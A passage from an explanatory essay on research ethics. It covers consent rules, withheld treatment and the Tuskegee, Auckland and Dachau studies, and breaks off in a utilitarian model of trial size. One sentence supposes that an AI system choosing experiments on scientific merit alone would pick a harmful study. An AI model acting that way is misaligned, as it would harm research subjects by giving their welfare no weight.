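# Whether scientific value can justify withholding information or treatment from research subjects, and where inquiry should stop

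## What can research withhold from people, and what rules apply?

Research with human subjects is the study of living people, or of information that identifies them, to learn something that applies to others too. It includes drug trials, psychology experiments, surveys and many studies of medical records. Researchers can sometimes learn more by withholding treatment or information from their subjects. A drug trial gives a clearer result if some of the patients do not get the drug, and a psychologist studying honesty learns little from people who know that honesty is the topic. Research ethics concerns what researchers owe the people they study. Since the 1940s, judges, physicians and governments have written codes and regulations that set out some of these obligations.

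Scientific value is how much a study would add to knowledge, apart from its effects on its subjects. Social value is how much that knowledge can be expected to benefit people. A study can have plenty of scientific value but very little social value.

### Research and medical care

A doctor treats a patient for that patient's good, while a researcher aims at general knowledge. The *Belmont Report* (1979), written by a US national commission, gave this distinction its standard form. It defines "practice" as interventions designed solely to improve an individual patient's well-being, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines "research" as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to "generalizable knowledge", usually under a written plan called a protocol.

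Novelty does not decide the matter. A surgeon who improvises a new technique to save one patient is practising medicine, however experimental the technique. A surgeon who assigns patients to two old techniques in order to compare them is doing research. (The commission did want doctors to put radical innovations through formal research early.)

The aim matters because it changes whose interests come first. The theologian Curran (1975), in *Ethical Considerations in Human Experimentation*, observed that for a long time good medicine and good morality could coincide, since both were judged by the patient's good. He saw a different kind of problem when the main benefit goes to medical knowledge or other people. Patients trust their physicians to act for them, and Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, warned that this trust may be misplaced in research, where the physician follows a protocol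 regardless of the individual's best interest.

Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, trace the sharp line between research and practice to the Belmont commission and call its approach a "segregation model". The commission itself conceded that real cases are less clear, since a trial of a therapy often enrols people who need the therapy. Its solution was that any activity containing an element of research should undergo review to protect the subjects.

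### A small trial

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people who average eight headache days a month to test a new migraine drug. If all 200 take the drug and the average falls to five, the researchers can't tell how much of the drop the drug caused. People tend to join a migraine study when their headaches are unusually bad, so many of them would have improved anyway. Others feel better because they expect to.

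So a computer randomly assigns 100 people to the drug and 100 to a control group, whose members do not receive the treatment being tested and are compared with those who do. The control group takes a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. After three months, the drug group averages five headache days a month and the control group six. The drug itself prevents about one headache day a month, a third of what it first seemed to prevent.

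This design is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign patients at random because doctors might otherwise steer the sicker ones toward the drug, and the groups would differ before treatment began. Patients also count their own headache days, and someone who knows she is on the placebo may count differently. Blinding addresses this by withholding from participants which pill they take. In a double-blind trial, the researchers who assess them do not know either.

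Getting this result meant that 100 people with migraine went three months without a drug that would have helped them a little, and that none of the 200 participants knew which group they were in.

Researchers may also withhold treatment by delaying it, for example by putting the control group on a waiting list. Or they may only observe the disease, as US researchers did at Tuskegee with poor black men who had untreated syphilis. A control group does not have to go untreated, since researchers can give it the best existing drug and test whether the new one does better.

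Group assignment is the easiest information to justify withholding, because participants can agree beforehand that some of them will get a placebo and that nobody will tell them who. Hiding a study's purpose is harder to reconcile with consent. A psychologist may leave the purpose out, which is incomplete disclosure (omitting facts without stating anything false), or invent a false one, which is deception (deliberately causing subjects to believe something false about the study). In the most extreme case, people don't know there is a study at all, so they can't agree to take part or refuse.

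Withholding information can wrong someone even when nobody expects physical harm. Fletcher, in *Human Experimentation*, describes how two physicians injected cancer cells into 22 seriously ill hospital patients to test their immune response, without telling them what kind of cells these were. The physicians thought the cells were harmless, but in 1966 the New York Regents, who had authority over medical licences in the state, found them guilty of obtaining consent fraudulently because they had withheld a fact the patients needed to decide. The Regents suspended both licences for a year, then stayed the suspension on condition of good behaviour.

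### Informed consent

Informed consent means that a person understands what a study involves and voluntarily agrees to take part. The Belmont commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

The commission suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard for how much information research subjects should receive. It rejected the custom of the profession as a standard because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. It also doubted the test then popular in malpractice law, based on what a reasonable patient would want to know. A research subject takes risks that she does not need to take for her own care, so she may want to know considerably more than a patient would.

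Consent requires comprehension, so researchers must find out whether subjects have understood, and this duty grows with the risk. Consent must also be voluntary, which rules out coercion, meaning a threat of harm to secure agreement, and undue influence, such as an excessive reward.

The main US regulation, known as the Common Rule, turns these ideas into a list. Under the version in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) (HHS is the federal health department), an investigator must normally tell each prospective subject:

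- that the study is research, what it is for, how long it lasts, what will happen and which procedures are experimental
- the foreseeable risks, and any benefits to the subject or to others
- other treatments that might be to the subject's advantage
- how far the records will stay confidential
- whom to contact with questions or after an injury and, if the risk is more than minimal, whether compensation or treatment is available
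- that the subject may refuse, or leave at any time, without penalty

There is a further item for studies that collect identifiable data or specimens, about their use in later research.

The requirement to disclose other treatments applies to placebo trials. A migraine patient should hear what she could take outside the trial before she agrees to join one that might give her a placebo for three months. The honesty researcher cannot meet the requirement to disclose the study's purpose, so he needs a waiver of consent, which is an ethics board's permission to run a study without some or all of the usual consent. A board can grant a waiver only under set conditions.

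### The ethics board

An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. US federal policy began to require such committees in 1966, when, as Fletcher reports, the Surgeon General made research grants conditional on review by a committee of the investigator's institutional associates. The committee had to check how investigators protected subjects' rights and welfare, how they obtained consent, and whether the risks were proportionate to the potential medical benefits.

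The Common Rule requires a review board to have at least five members, including at least one who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one who has no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and it can later suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can stop an approved study, but they cannot let one proceed without the board's approval.

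To approve a study, the board must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, select subjects equitably and will seek consent as the regulation requires. It must also find the risks reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". The board can therefore approve a study that offers its subjects no benefit, and more important knowledge can justify a larger risk. Consent is a separate requirement, and the importance of the knowledge does not count toward it.

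The board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research. Its job is to protect the people in the study, and it is largely not responsible for judging whether the world would be better off without the answer.

### Where the rules came from

*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) is a list of ten principles that American judges set out in their judgment on Nazi doctors. The prosecution had charged 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, over murderous experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Defence lawyers argued that the good of the state comes before that of the individual, and pointed to dangerous American malaria experiments on prisoners. Shuster describes the difficulty this caused the prosecution. Its first ethics witness, the German psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand, also condemned the American research.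 Its second, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, defended the malaria experiments, saying the prisoners had volunteered. But under cross-examination Ivy admitted that no written research principles had existed in the United States before December 1946, and that the American Medical Association had drawn up its own specifically for the trial.

The Nuremberg judges accepted that experiments can yield results for the good of society that no other method can provide. The second principle of *The Nuremberg Code* makes this a necessary condition for an experiment, but the first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". According to Shuster, the absolute requirement of consent and the subject's right to end his own participation were both new. The Code requires legal capacity to consent, rules out "fraud" and "deceit", and obliges the experimenter to reveal the purpose of the experiment.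 Read literally, it prohibits research on small children and any study in which a psychologist hides what he is testing.

For some years many people assumed that such abuses belonged to Nazism. Curran describes the feeling that they could not occur in a civilised society, and how Henry Beecher's work did much to weaken it. In 1966 Beecher, a professor of anaesthesiology at Harvard and himself a medical researcher, published summaries in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 22 experiments that he considered unethical or questionably ethical. He showed that the problem also existed in ordinary medical science, though he added no new principle.

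Congress set up the Belmont commission in 1974. Existing codes consisted of rules that sometimes conflicted and were often hard to apply, so the commission wanted broader principles for judging them. Its report names three. Respect for persons is the basis of consent. Beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and maximise benefit, is the basis for weighing risks. Justice governs who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission acknowledged that these principles do not settle every case. It accepted that the interests of others may sometimes justify the risks to a subject, provided that researchers protect the subject's rights, but held that no benefit can justify brutal or inhumane treatment.

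In 1991, HHS and more than a dozen other federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, which gave the Belmont principles regulatory force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule stayed virtually unchanged until 2017, when it underwent a major revision in response to the growth of research on stored data and tissue.

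The World Medical Association first adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's own international statement on research ethics, in 1964. According to Shuster, earlier versions tried to make committee review a supplement to consent and, in "therapeutic research", a replacement for it as the central principle. The association adopted the current text in October 2024 after a 30-month revision, according to its announcement, *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024). Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) lists changes including guidance on consent as an ongoing process, stronger language on community engagement, and an emphasis on including underrepresented groups responsibly. The Declaration also has its own rule on placebos.

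### Whom the rules bind

Binding rules cover much less research than this list of documents might suggest. Shuster found that by 1997 no nation had adopted the Nuremberg Code in its entirety as law, although its requirement of consent had entered international law through a 1966 United Nations covenant. The Declaration of Helsinki also has legal force only where a legislature or regulator writes it into binding rules.

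The Common Rule is law, but it covers only research that federal departments conduct or support, mostly through funding. Departments may not fund human research that fails to meet it, according to Health Information & the Law, a guide to US health regulation. Drugs and other medical products come under separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, so a company that pays for its own drug trial still needs consent and board review. The FDA proposed to bring the two sets of rules closer together in *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022), but had not finalised the proposal as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. HHS is considering another revision of the Common Rule to reduce the burden on researchers and boards, possibly with wider exemptions.

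HHS's text of the Common Rule defines its scope to exclude journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and authorised intelligence and defence operations. The rule also does not cover research on data stripped of identifying details, though the Congressional Research Service reports concern that AI and other new technologies make it easier to work out whose data they are.

The largest gap concerns private companies. Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research?* describes an earlier government proposal to extend the rules to every study at an institution that receives federal funding, whoever pays for the study. The current text has no such clause, and even that proposal would not have covered a firm that takes no federal money. A web company that uses its own money and tests no medical product can assign its users at random to two versions of a page, just as the computer assigned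 the migraine patients, and neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules require it to tell them. State law may still apply to such a firm, and some firms may set up their own reviews.

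## Would purely scientific criteria approve unethical experiments?

A web company that experiments on its users with its own money may need neither their consent nor an ethics board's approval. Other scientists can still judge its work by asking whether the experiment was sound and the result worth having. If that kind of judgement ruled out abusive experiments by itself, the gaps in the law would matter much less. A short argument suggests that it does not:

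1. Scientists rank possible studies by validity (whether the design can support the conclusion), by novelty, and by explanatory reach (how much else the result would help to explain).
2. Harm to the subjects is not one of these criteria.
3. Some harmful studies rank highest.
4. So someone who chose studies by these criteria alone would choose some harmful ones, and any limit has to come from somewhere else.

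Suppose a doctor wants to know how often certain abnormal cells on the cervix turn into cancer. She could follow women whose doctors have removed the cells, but that would tell her almost nothing about what the cells would have done. She could follow women who refused treatment or missed their appointments, but those women probably differ from other patients in ways that affect their health. Or she could pick women at random, leave the cells untreated and wait thirty years. The random design gives the most valid answer, so she would choose it if validity were her only criterion, even though it will kill some of the women.

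Harm to subjects can count indirectly under purely scientific criteria, because subjects who die or drop out early leave gaps in the data. The statistical objection is to the gaps rather than the harm. Deaths that the investigators record properly do not damage the data, and in a study of how a disease kills people, those deaths are the data the investigators need.

Whether harmful studies really do rank highest is a factual matter, and the most notorious experiments turn out to be poor evidence for it.

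### Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing untreated syphilis in Macon County, Alabama. The study included 399 black men with syphilis and 201 without, according to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers did not get informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments including syphilis, anaemia and fatigue.

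Brandt (1978), in *Racism and Research*, reconstructed the design of the Tuskegee study from letters in the National Archives. The US Public Health Service wanted to know the natural course of latent syphilis, the stage in which the early symptoms have gone but the infection remains. Its physicians planned to spend six months finding infected men aged 25 to 60, examining and X-raying them, and then giving them spinal taps to look for syphilis in the nervous system. They planned to treat nobody in the study. In 1933 they decided to continue until the men died, so that autopsies could confirm the findings. They recruited the uninfected control group only after that decision.

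The men came because they expected treatment, so the physicians pretended to give it. They handed out mercury ointment, which did not work, and later aspirin and tonic. A letter inviting the men to the spinal tap, a painful test with no benefit to them, called it "special free treatment". The Service also tried to keep other doctors from treating the men, and in 1934 it asked local physicians to cooperate. When the army drafted some of the men in 1941 and told them to start treatment, the Service gave the draft board a list of 256 men to exclude from treatment, and the board agreed. Penicillin was widely available by the early 1950s, but the Service did not offer it to the men.

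White (2020) disputes some of this in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*. He points out that the study's published tables list men who received penicillin. He also says that "bad blood" was an ordinary way for doctors to tell patients they had syphilis, and that in 1958 the men got certificates thanking them for 25 years in a "medical research study". These points fairly correct the idea that nobody was treated and that the men heard nothing about research, but they don't justify the study. Most of the penicillin came from outside doctors, the certificates came 25 years too late to count as consent, and the spinal taps presented as treatment were diagnostic.

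By Brandt's account, at least 28 of the men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of advanced syphilis. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) reports that 40 wives were also infected and 19 children were born with the disease.

In 1936 the study's physicians reported that 16% of the infected men were free of signs of illness, against 61% of the control group. Ten years later they reported that the proportion of men who had died was nearly twice as high in the infected group as in the control group. A 1955 paper attributed about 30% of the deaths among autopsied infected men directly to syphilis. Vernal Cave, a physician who later helped to investigate the study, said of the researchers: "They proved a point, then proved a point, then proved a point." Doctors already knew that untreated syphilis was dangerous. J. E. Moore, a leading specialist, wrote in his 1933 textbook that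 treating the latent disease cut the chance of progression, relapse or death from 25–30% to about 5%.

The design was poor as well. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973), written for the federal government after the press exposed the study, found no sign of a written protocol. About a quarter of the supposedly untreated men had received some treatment by 1946. When men in the control group caught syphilis, the investigators moved them into the infected group, which then no longer consisted only of men with late latent disease. Physicians surveyed the men five times in forty years, with nothing to ensure that their examinations and judgments were consistent. The panel called the long-term study "scientifically unsound" and its results "disproportionately meager" compared with the risks.

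In hindsight, Tuskegee scores badly on validity and novelty, but the people running it thought it would score very well. The Surgeon General called Macon County an "unparalleled opportunity" that researchers probably could not find anywhere else. Moore had said that nobody should repeat an earlier study in Oslo, whose director withheld treatment from almost 2,000 patients. Yet he advised the Tuskegee physicians that their study would be of "immense value", because he believed syphilis in black patients was "almost a different disease". That belief made the study look new. Scientists have to rank studies before they know the results, and here their racial assumptions affected the ranking.

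### The Auckland study

Between 1965 and 1974, doctors at the National Women's Hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, withheld treatment from many women with CIN3, also called stage 0 carcinoma. In this condition, the cervix has severely abnormal cells on its surface that have not yet invaded the tissue beneath. The gynaecologist in charge, Herbert Green, doubted that CIN3 usually leads to cancer. A judicial inquiry reviewed the women's treatment in 1987–88 and sent those who might still need care to independent doctors.

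McCredie and colleagues (2008), in *Natural history of cervical neoplasia and risk of invasive cancer in women*, used what the hospital had done to measure how dangerous CIN3 is. They re-examined the records and tissue samples of the 1,229 women whose treatment the inquiry had reviewed, and searched cancer and death registers for their outcomes. After exclusions, they had outcomes for 1,063 women. The women's care had varied enough that the researchers could compare those whose doctors took only a small sample for diagnosis with those who got proper treatment.

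| Group | Women | Invasive cancer within 30 years | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small biopsy only | 143 | 31.3% | 22.7–42.3% |
| Those of the 143 who still had disease within two years | 92 | 50.3% | 37.3–64.9% |
| Adequate or probably adequate initial treatment, usual care after that | 593 | 0.7% | 0.3–1.9% |

At these rates, about 45 of the 143 women who had only a biopsy would develop cancer within thirty years, compared with an expected one if all had received proper treatment. The natural course of the disease is probably clearest in the women whose disease persisted, since a biopsy can accidentally remove a small lesion.

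The women weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and the confidence intervals are wide, but a difference this large is hard to explain by anything except treatment. McCredie and colleagues describe their figures as "the most valid direct estimates yet available" of how often CIN3 becomes invasive cancer, a risk they say was poorly defined before. In validity and novelty, this is about the best evidence one could expect on the question.

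McCredie and colleagues did careful work in 2008 and harmed nobody, so one could object that the hospital's own study deserves no credit for the good science. That is partly right. But they could compare treated with untreated women only because earlier doctors had left some untreated, and their estimate is valuable because so many women went without treatment for so long. A planned study that chose at random which women went untreated would have been more valid still. Auckland is therefore good evidence that a harmful study can rank highest on purely scientific criteria.

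### The Dachau experiments

The German air force was losing airmen who survived being shot down over the North Sea and then died of cold. From August 1942, physicians immersed prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp in ice water to find out how hypothermia kills and how to revive its victims. Pozos's *Nazi Hypothermia Research* describes a tank two metres in each direction, with water between 2.3 and 12°C. Some prisoners wore flying suits and life jackets, and others were naked. The physicians tracked their temperature, heartbeat, blood and urine, then tried to rewarm them with hot baths, blankets, massage, heated sleeping bags and other methods.

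They reported that people died when their core temperature fell to between 24.2 and 25.7°C, that hot baths rewarmed people best, and that alcohol did not slow cooling. They also described a continued fall in core temperature after rescue, now called afterdrop, and used it to explain why some airmen died after being brought aboard a ship.

Pozos sees no reason to doubt the accuracy of these data. Sigmund Rascher, the physician most closely associated with the experiments, collaborated with two trained scientists on the main report, and a military organisation supervised the work. Berger (1990), in *Nazi Science*, reviewed the same experiments and found "critical shortcomings in scientific content and credibility". A 2020 review of rewarming research, *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, also quotes Berger as finding that the experimenters had no orderly protocol,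 used inadequate methods, drew conclusions their facts did not support, and left evidence of falsified data.

Berger has the better case. An organisation can check its scientists only if people in it feel free to object, and Pozos himself notes that those who questioned Nazi projects risked prosecution or death. The basic counts also conflict. Leo Alexander, the American army doctor who analysed the captured records, reported 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths, whereas one of Rascher's assistants reported 280 to 300 subjects and 80 to 90 deaths. With death counts this far apart, the table of lethal temperatures is hard to trust. Some prisoners were also emaciated and cooled faster than others, so the results would have been a doubtful guide to the survival of well-fed airmen.

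The Dachau hypothermia experiments produced little new knowledge. According to Pozos, most of the findings had already come from animal experiments. A Russian scientist had shown the value of rapid rewarming in 1894, a German group had rediscovered it in guinea pigs, and by 1942 it was the recommended treatment. He thinks the physicians could have learned most of the rest by cooling air force volunteers by two or three degrees, without endangering their lives.

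### Is unethical science simply bad science?

Two of these three studies were bad science, and people sometimes infer from such cases that cruelty spoils the data. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quotes the journal's view that the Nazi experiments violated human standards so grossly that they were "not to be trusted at all". If cruelty always spoiled the data, scientific criteria would exclude cruel experiments after all.

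This makes some sense, because an investigator who does not care what happens to his subjects may not care about getting the details right either, and one who has to hide his work loses the benefit of criticism. Rascher wanted a university post, but the first faculties he approached could not read his thesis because it was secret.

But Tuskegee's scientific flaws could have been fixed without helping the men. The panel complained that many of the "untreated" men had received treatment. The scientific remedy would have been to keep them from getting any, which the Public Health Service was already trying to do. A written protocol and standard examinations would have made the results more reliable without making any of the men healthier. Even the lying helped the data in one respect. Brandt observes that the men believed government doctors were already looking after them, so they saw no need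 to seek treatment elsewhere. If they had known the truth, more of them would have found penicillin, and fewer of the infected men would have gone untreated.

The same is true of the Dachau hypothermia experiments. With a proper protocol, honest records and healthy prisoners, the physicians would have produced a much better study of people freezing to death. So the link between cruelty and bad data is at best a tendency that depends on the investigator, and a careful, honest one could get good data from a cruel experiment.

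Benedek (1978), in *The 'Tuskegee Study' of syphilis*, assessed the study against both general principles of scientific investigation and moral ones. Assessing both is sensible because a scientifically sound study can still be unethical. Someone who objects to Tuskegee mainly because its data were poor could not make the same objection to the Auckland study, where the data were good.

### Merton's norms

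The list of criteria above may be too short, because scientists also have an ethic of their own. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of it in 1942, describing four norms. *Universalism* means judging a claim by impersonal standards, whatever the race, nationality or rank of the person who makes it. *Communism*, in an unusual sense of the word, means that findings belong to everyone and scientists should not keep them secret. *Disinterestedness* means that scientists answer to one another in a way that discourages fraud and self-serving claims. *Organised scepticism* means withholding judgement until the evidence is in and then testing it hard.

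Much of what was wrong at Dachau violated these norms, since the work was secret and the data were probably falsified. The race theory behind Tuskegee also conflicts with them, because sceptical scientists should have demanded evidence that syphilis was a different disease in black men. But the norms only cover how scientists treat claims and colleagues. Unless one reads into them a duty to experimental subjects that Merton did not list, a researcher could follow all four while leaving equal numbers of black and white patients untreated.

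Tuskegee is a fairly direct test of this question because the study was not secret. Its physicians read their first paper at the 1936 meeting of the American Medical Association and kept publishing every four to six years into the 1960s. The study's title made clear that the men were untreated. Other doctors could therefore have objected, but scientific openness did not give them a reason to, and Brandt found no significant protest from the medical community in forty years.

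Leys (2004) offers a richer list in *The Scientist's Code of Ethics*, a reprinted essay from the years after the Second World War. He found that scientists' professional codes come down to three commands: seek true knowledge, publish it, and do what you can to see that people use it for the good of mankind. The third command is a moral one, but it covers only how knowledge is used, not how scientists obtain it. A physician at Tuskegee who hoped to improve the control of syphilis could have felt that he was obeying it. Leys also interprets the duty to seek knowledge as meaning, in effect, "Do not stop inquiry", so that duty is unlikely to provide a limit.

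The codes that scientific societies have adopted since then often include rules about human subjects. Those rules came from moral argument, public scandal and law, and they don't follow from the aim of finding things out. Counting them as part of science would refute the argument only by redefining "scientific criteria" as whatever scientists have agreed to respect.

### Who does the choosing?

Leys also questions the wording of the argument, writing that science "makes no choices" and that scientists make them instead. A criterion such as validity can't approve an experiment by itself. Somebody has to adopt the rule of running whichever study ranks highest, and doing so is already a decision about what matters.

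This is correct, so the argument applies to people and procedures that select experiments by scientific merit alone, such as an investigator, a funding committee or an AI system. They would choose a harmful study if it ranked highest. Choosing on "purely scientific" grounds isn't neutral, because leaving harm out of the decision gives it a weight of zero.

Scientists rarely make decisions on purely scientific criteria, but some have come close. In 1969 the government's Center for Disease Control asked a committee of medical and public health experts whether the Tuskegee study should continue. According to the Tuskegee panel, the committee met for three hours and ten minutes and listed what it could still learn, such as how blood tests relate to illness from syphilis. It also considered the survivors' safety, because members worried that penicillin could set off a dangerous reaction in men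 with heart disease. One doctor argued for stopping the study and treating the men, but the consensus was to continue. J. Lawton Smith, an ophthalmologist on the committee, said, "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it." He was probably right that nobody would repeat the study, and by purely scientific criteria that is a good reason to continue it.

The physiologist Claude Bernard had set a different limit a century earlier. In an 1865 passage that Brandt reprints, Bernard holds that one must never perform an experiment on a person that might harm him to any extent, even if the result would be "highly advantageous to science". He calls this rule a principle of "medical and surgical morality". Applied literally, it would forbid a lot of modern research, including any study with small risks and no benefit to the subject. But it places the limit outside science, as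 the argument requires.

Bernard's rule also shows that medicine had standards for condemning Tuskegee long before 1975. By 1933 his book was almost seventy years old, and the leading textbooks recommended treating latent syphilis. The profession lacked people willing to apply those standards to poor black men in Alabama. The journal editor Ingelfinger, in *The Unethical in Medical Ethics*, thought Tuskegee "dreadfully wrong" by the standards of 1975, but asked who could be sure that he would have stood up and said so in 1933, or even in 1953. That is a good question for anyone who feels superior to the doctors involved, but it doesn't show that the standards were missing.

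### The cost in trust

Researchers depend on people who will volunteer, tell the truth and let a doctor examine them. When an abusive study is exposed, people can become less willing to do these things, which makes many later studies harder to run. So even a scientist who cares only about knowledge may have a reason to avoid such a study.

The trust destroyed by one scandal is difficult to measure, but researchers can compare people's behavior before and after the Associated Press broke the Tuskegee story in 1972. Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, reasoned that the news would have most affected people who resembled the victims, so they combined three comparisons: older black men with other groups (white men or black women), the years before 1972 with the years after, and places nearer to Tuskegee with places farther away. If the news drove black men away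 from doctors, their visits should have fallen after 1972 relative to everyone else's, and fallen most near Tuskegee.

Alsan and Wanamaker found that for each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, black men made 1.29 fewer outpatient visits a year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to black women. These differences equal 20–30% of the average for black men before the disclosure. Black men's death rates rose by roughly 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to black women. From these figures, they estimated that the disclosure cut black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years. This would account for about 35% of the 1980 gap in life expectancy between black and white men of that age, which was about 3.9 years.

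The weak point is using distance from Tuskegee as a proxy for how strongly people identified with the victims. Anything else that happened to older black men in that part of the South after 1972 would look the same in the data. Alsan and Wanamaker checked for this by comparing white men with white women, and black women with white women, and found no similar pattern. When they measured distance from other places instead, the effect was nearly always smaller. They also found that black men living nearer to Macon County trusted doctors less, but that finding comes from a survey done in 1998, 26 years after the news broke.

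In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, Kaestner (2024) reexamines the evidence and rejects the result. He agrees that such a study could plausibly have made black people mistrust doctors. But he concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that there is no credible evidence that Tuskegee raised mortality among black men. The estimate of 1.4 years is therefore contested. It would be reasonable to believe that the disclosure damaged trust without having a firm idea of how many people died as a result.

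Even if the larger estimate is right, it mostly measures harm to patients' health, and only indirectly harm to science. Many people believe that Tuskegee also made minority groups less willing to join studies. That would harm science directly, but data on doctor visits and death rates can't establish that it happened.

A more basic problem with relying on trust to set the limit is that harm reduces trust only if people find out about it. Alsan and Wanamaker measured the effect of the Tuskegee study's disclosure. In the forty years before that, the study did little or nothing to reduce public confidence in the Public Health Service, because hardly anyone outside medicine had heard of it. An investigator who worries only about losing trust can avoid harming people or make sure they never find out, and the second may be easier. The Tuskegee physicians reasoned this way. In 1933, one warned that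 if local people learned that free hospital care meant an autopsy, they would all leave the county, and his colleague replied that he had no intention of letting it be generally known.

Lost trust is a good reason not to run abusive studies, but a valuable enough result could outweigh it. Whether such a result could also outweigh a person's claim not to be harmed is a question for moral theory.

### Studies that teach nothing

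Scientific criteria can still rule studies out. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987, in *Scientific Value and Validity as Ethical Requirements for Research*, that a study without scientific value or validity is unethical for that reason alone. The reasoning is that researchers ask people to accept some risk, or at least some trouble, for the sake of knowledge, and they do so under false pretences if the study can't produce any knowledge.

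In the migraine trial from the previous section, the drug prevented about one headache day a month. If the trial had enrolled ten patients instead of 200, the ordinary variation between patients would have hidden a difference that small. Five people would still have spent three months on a placebo, and nobody would have learned whether the drug works. All ten might have given informed consent, but they would have agreed to help test a drug, which a trial that small couldn't do.

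The idea that scientific merit is necessary but not sufficient for an ethical study is older than Freedman's paper. The Nuremberg judges required an experiment to promise results that no other method could provide, and American ethics boards must weigh a study's risks against the importance of the knowledge it may produce. It was therefore fair to criticise the Tuskegee study for its bad design, even though a good design would not have justified it.

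It is easy to confuse scientific justification with ethical justification. The Tuskegee panel said that a study of untreated syphilis might have been justified before penicillin, given a clear protocol and suitable subjects who fully understood the study. Brandt found this questionable, because the dangers of untreated syphilis were already well established in 1932. Consent would have mattered morally in a way that a clear protocol would not, but it is hard to see why a man who understood the odds in Moore's textbook would have agreed to take part.

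In 1950 Oliver Wenger, one of the physicians behind the Tuskegee syphilis study, acknowledged that he and his colleagues had contributed to the men's ailments and shortened their lives. He concluded that they had a "high moral obligation" to the men who had died, which was to make this "the best study possible". But the surviving men needed penicillin, and a better study would have required withholding it from them.

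The people in charge also did not require scientific value when doing so would have helped the men. In 1970 James Lucas, an official in the government's venereal disease branch, wrote that nothing left to learn from the study would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis". Brandt reports that Lucas still recommended continuing it.

### Using the results

Henry Beecher, who wrote an influential 1966 exposé of unethical research, thought journals should refuse to publish improperly obtained data even when they were valuable. Ingelfinger reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* tried to follow this policy, while other editors preferred to publish valid results with an editorial identifying the ethical problem. Refusal makes most sense as a deterrent, because researchers want publications and have less reason to abuse subjects if journals won't publish the results.

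Deterrence now has little to do with the dispute over the Dachau data, which is about the dead and about today's patients. Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, set out both sides. The case for using the data is that nobody can undo the harm, and that discarding something that could save a life adds a second loss. The case against is that a researcher who knowingly builds on the experiments may become complicit in them, may signal to later scientists that atrocities are rewarded, and treats the victims as material again. One proposal they discuss would give control over the data to the victims, or to their families and representatives. Farahani and Janhonen themselves would permit use only for serious purposes, after approval by an international board that included representatives of the victims.

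Farahani and Janhonen describe how Pozos first used the Dachau data and argued for doing so, began to have doubts by 1987, and decided in 1992 that scientists should have access to them but not cite them. He left the choice to each researcher and chose not to use the data in his own work.

The debate tends to assume that refusing means losing something. Berger (1994), in *Ethics in scientific communication*, observed that scientists had kept calling the Dachau study valuable for almost fifty years. In a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*, Farnsworth credited the data with helping to save a young person who had nearly died of cold. But if rapid rewarming was already known from animals, as Pozos says it was, doctors did not need Dachau to learn it. Bad data can also mislead. According to the 2020 review of rewarming research, some of the Dachau conclusions seem to have survived the criticism.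 The Nazi physicians had suggested that afterdrop could cause dangerous heart rhythms, and many later papers warned against actively warming patients.

Anyone who proposes to use data from an unethical experiment should first show that the data are sound, and the Dachau data probably aren't. The Auckland figures are the harder case because they are sound. McCredie and colleagues opened their paper by calling the original study unethical, then published its results in full. They had not run the study, so their paper rewarded nobody for withholding treatment. A woman considering leaving her CIN3 untreated can learn from the results that her risk of cancer may be as high as one in two, and no doctor could ethically repeat the study to find that out.

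## Can benefit to future patients outweigh a subject's claims?

Suppose that what doctors learned from the women in the Auckland study eventually prevents a thousand cancers elsewhere. Almost nobody thinks this would justify having left the women untreated. Moral philosophers disagree about why, and their disagreement matters in practice for studies in which the subjects risk little and future patients could gain a lot.

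### Adding up the patients

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known group, add up everyone's well-being and count each person equally. They consider a study justified if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and no other method would work as well with less harm.

In 1963 two statisticians, Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton, separately gave this idea an exact form. Colton (1963), in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, considered a total of N patients with the same disease, a number now called the "patient horizon". N is finite because a newer treatment will eventually replace both treatments. Researchers give treatment A to n patients and treatment B to another n, and the rest then get whichever did better.

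During the trial, n patients get the worse treatment. If the trial points the wrong way, all N − 2n later patients get it too. The expected number of patients who receive the worse treatment is therefore

n + (N − 2n) × P(wrong choice)

and the best trial is the one whose n makes this number smallest.

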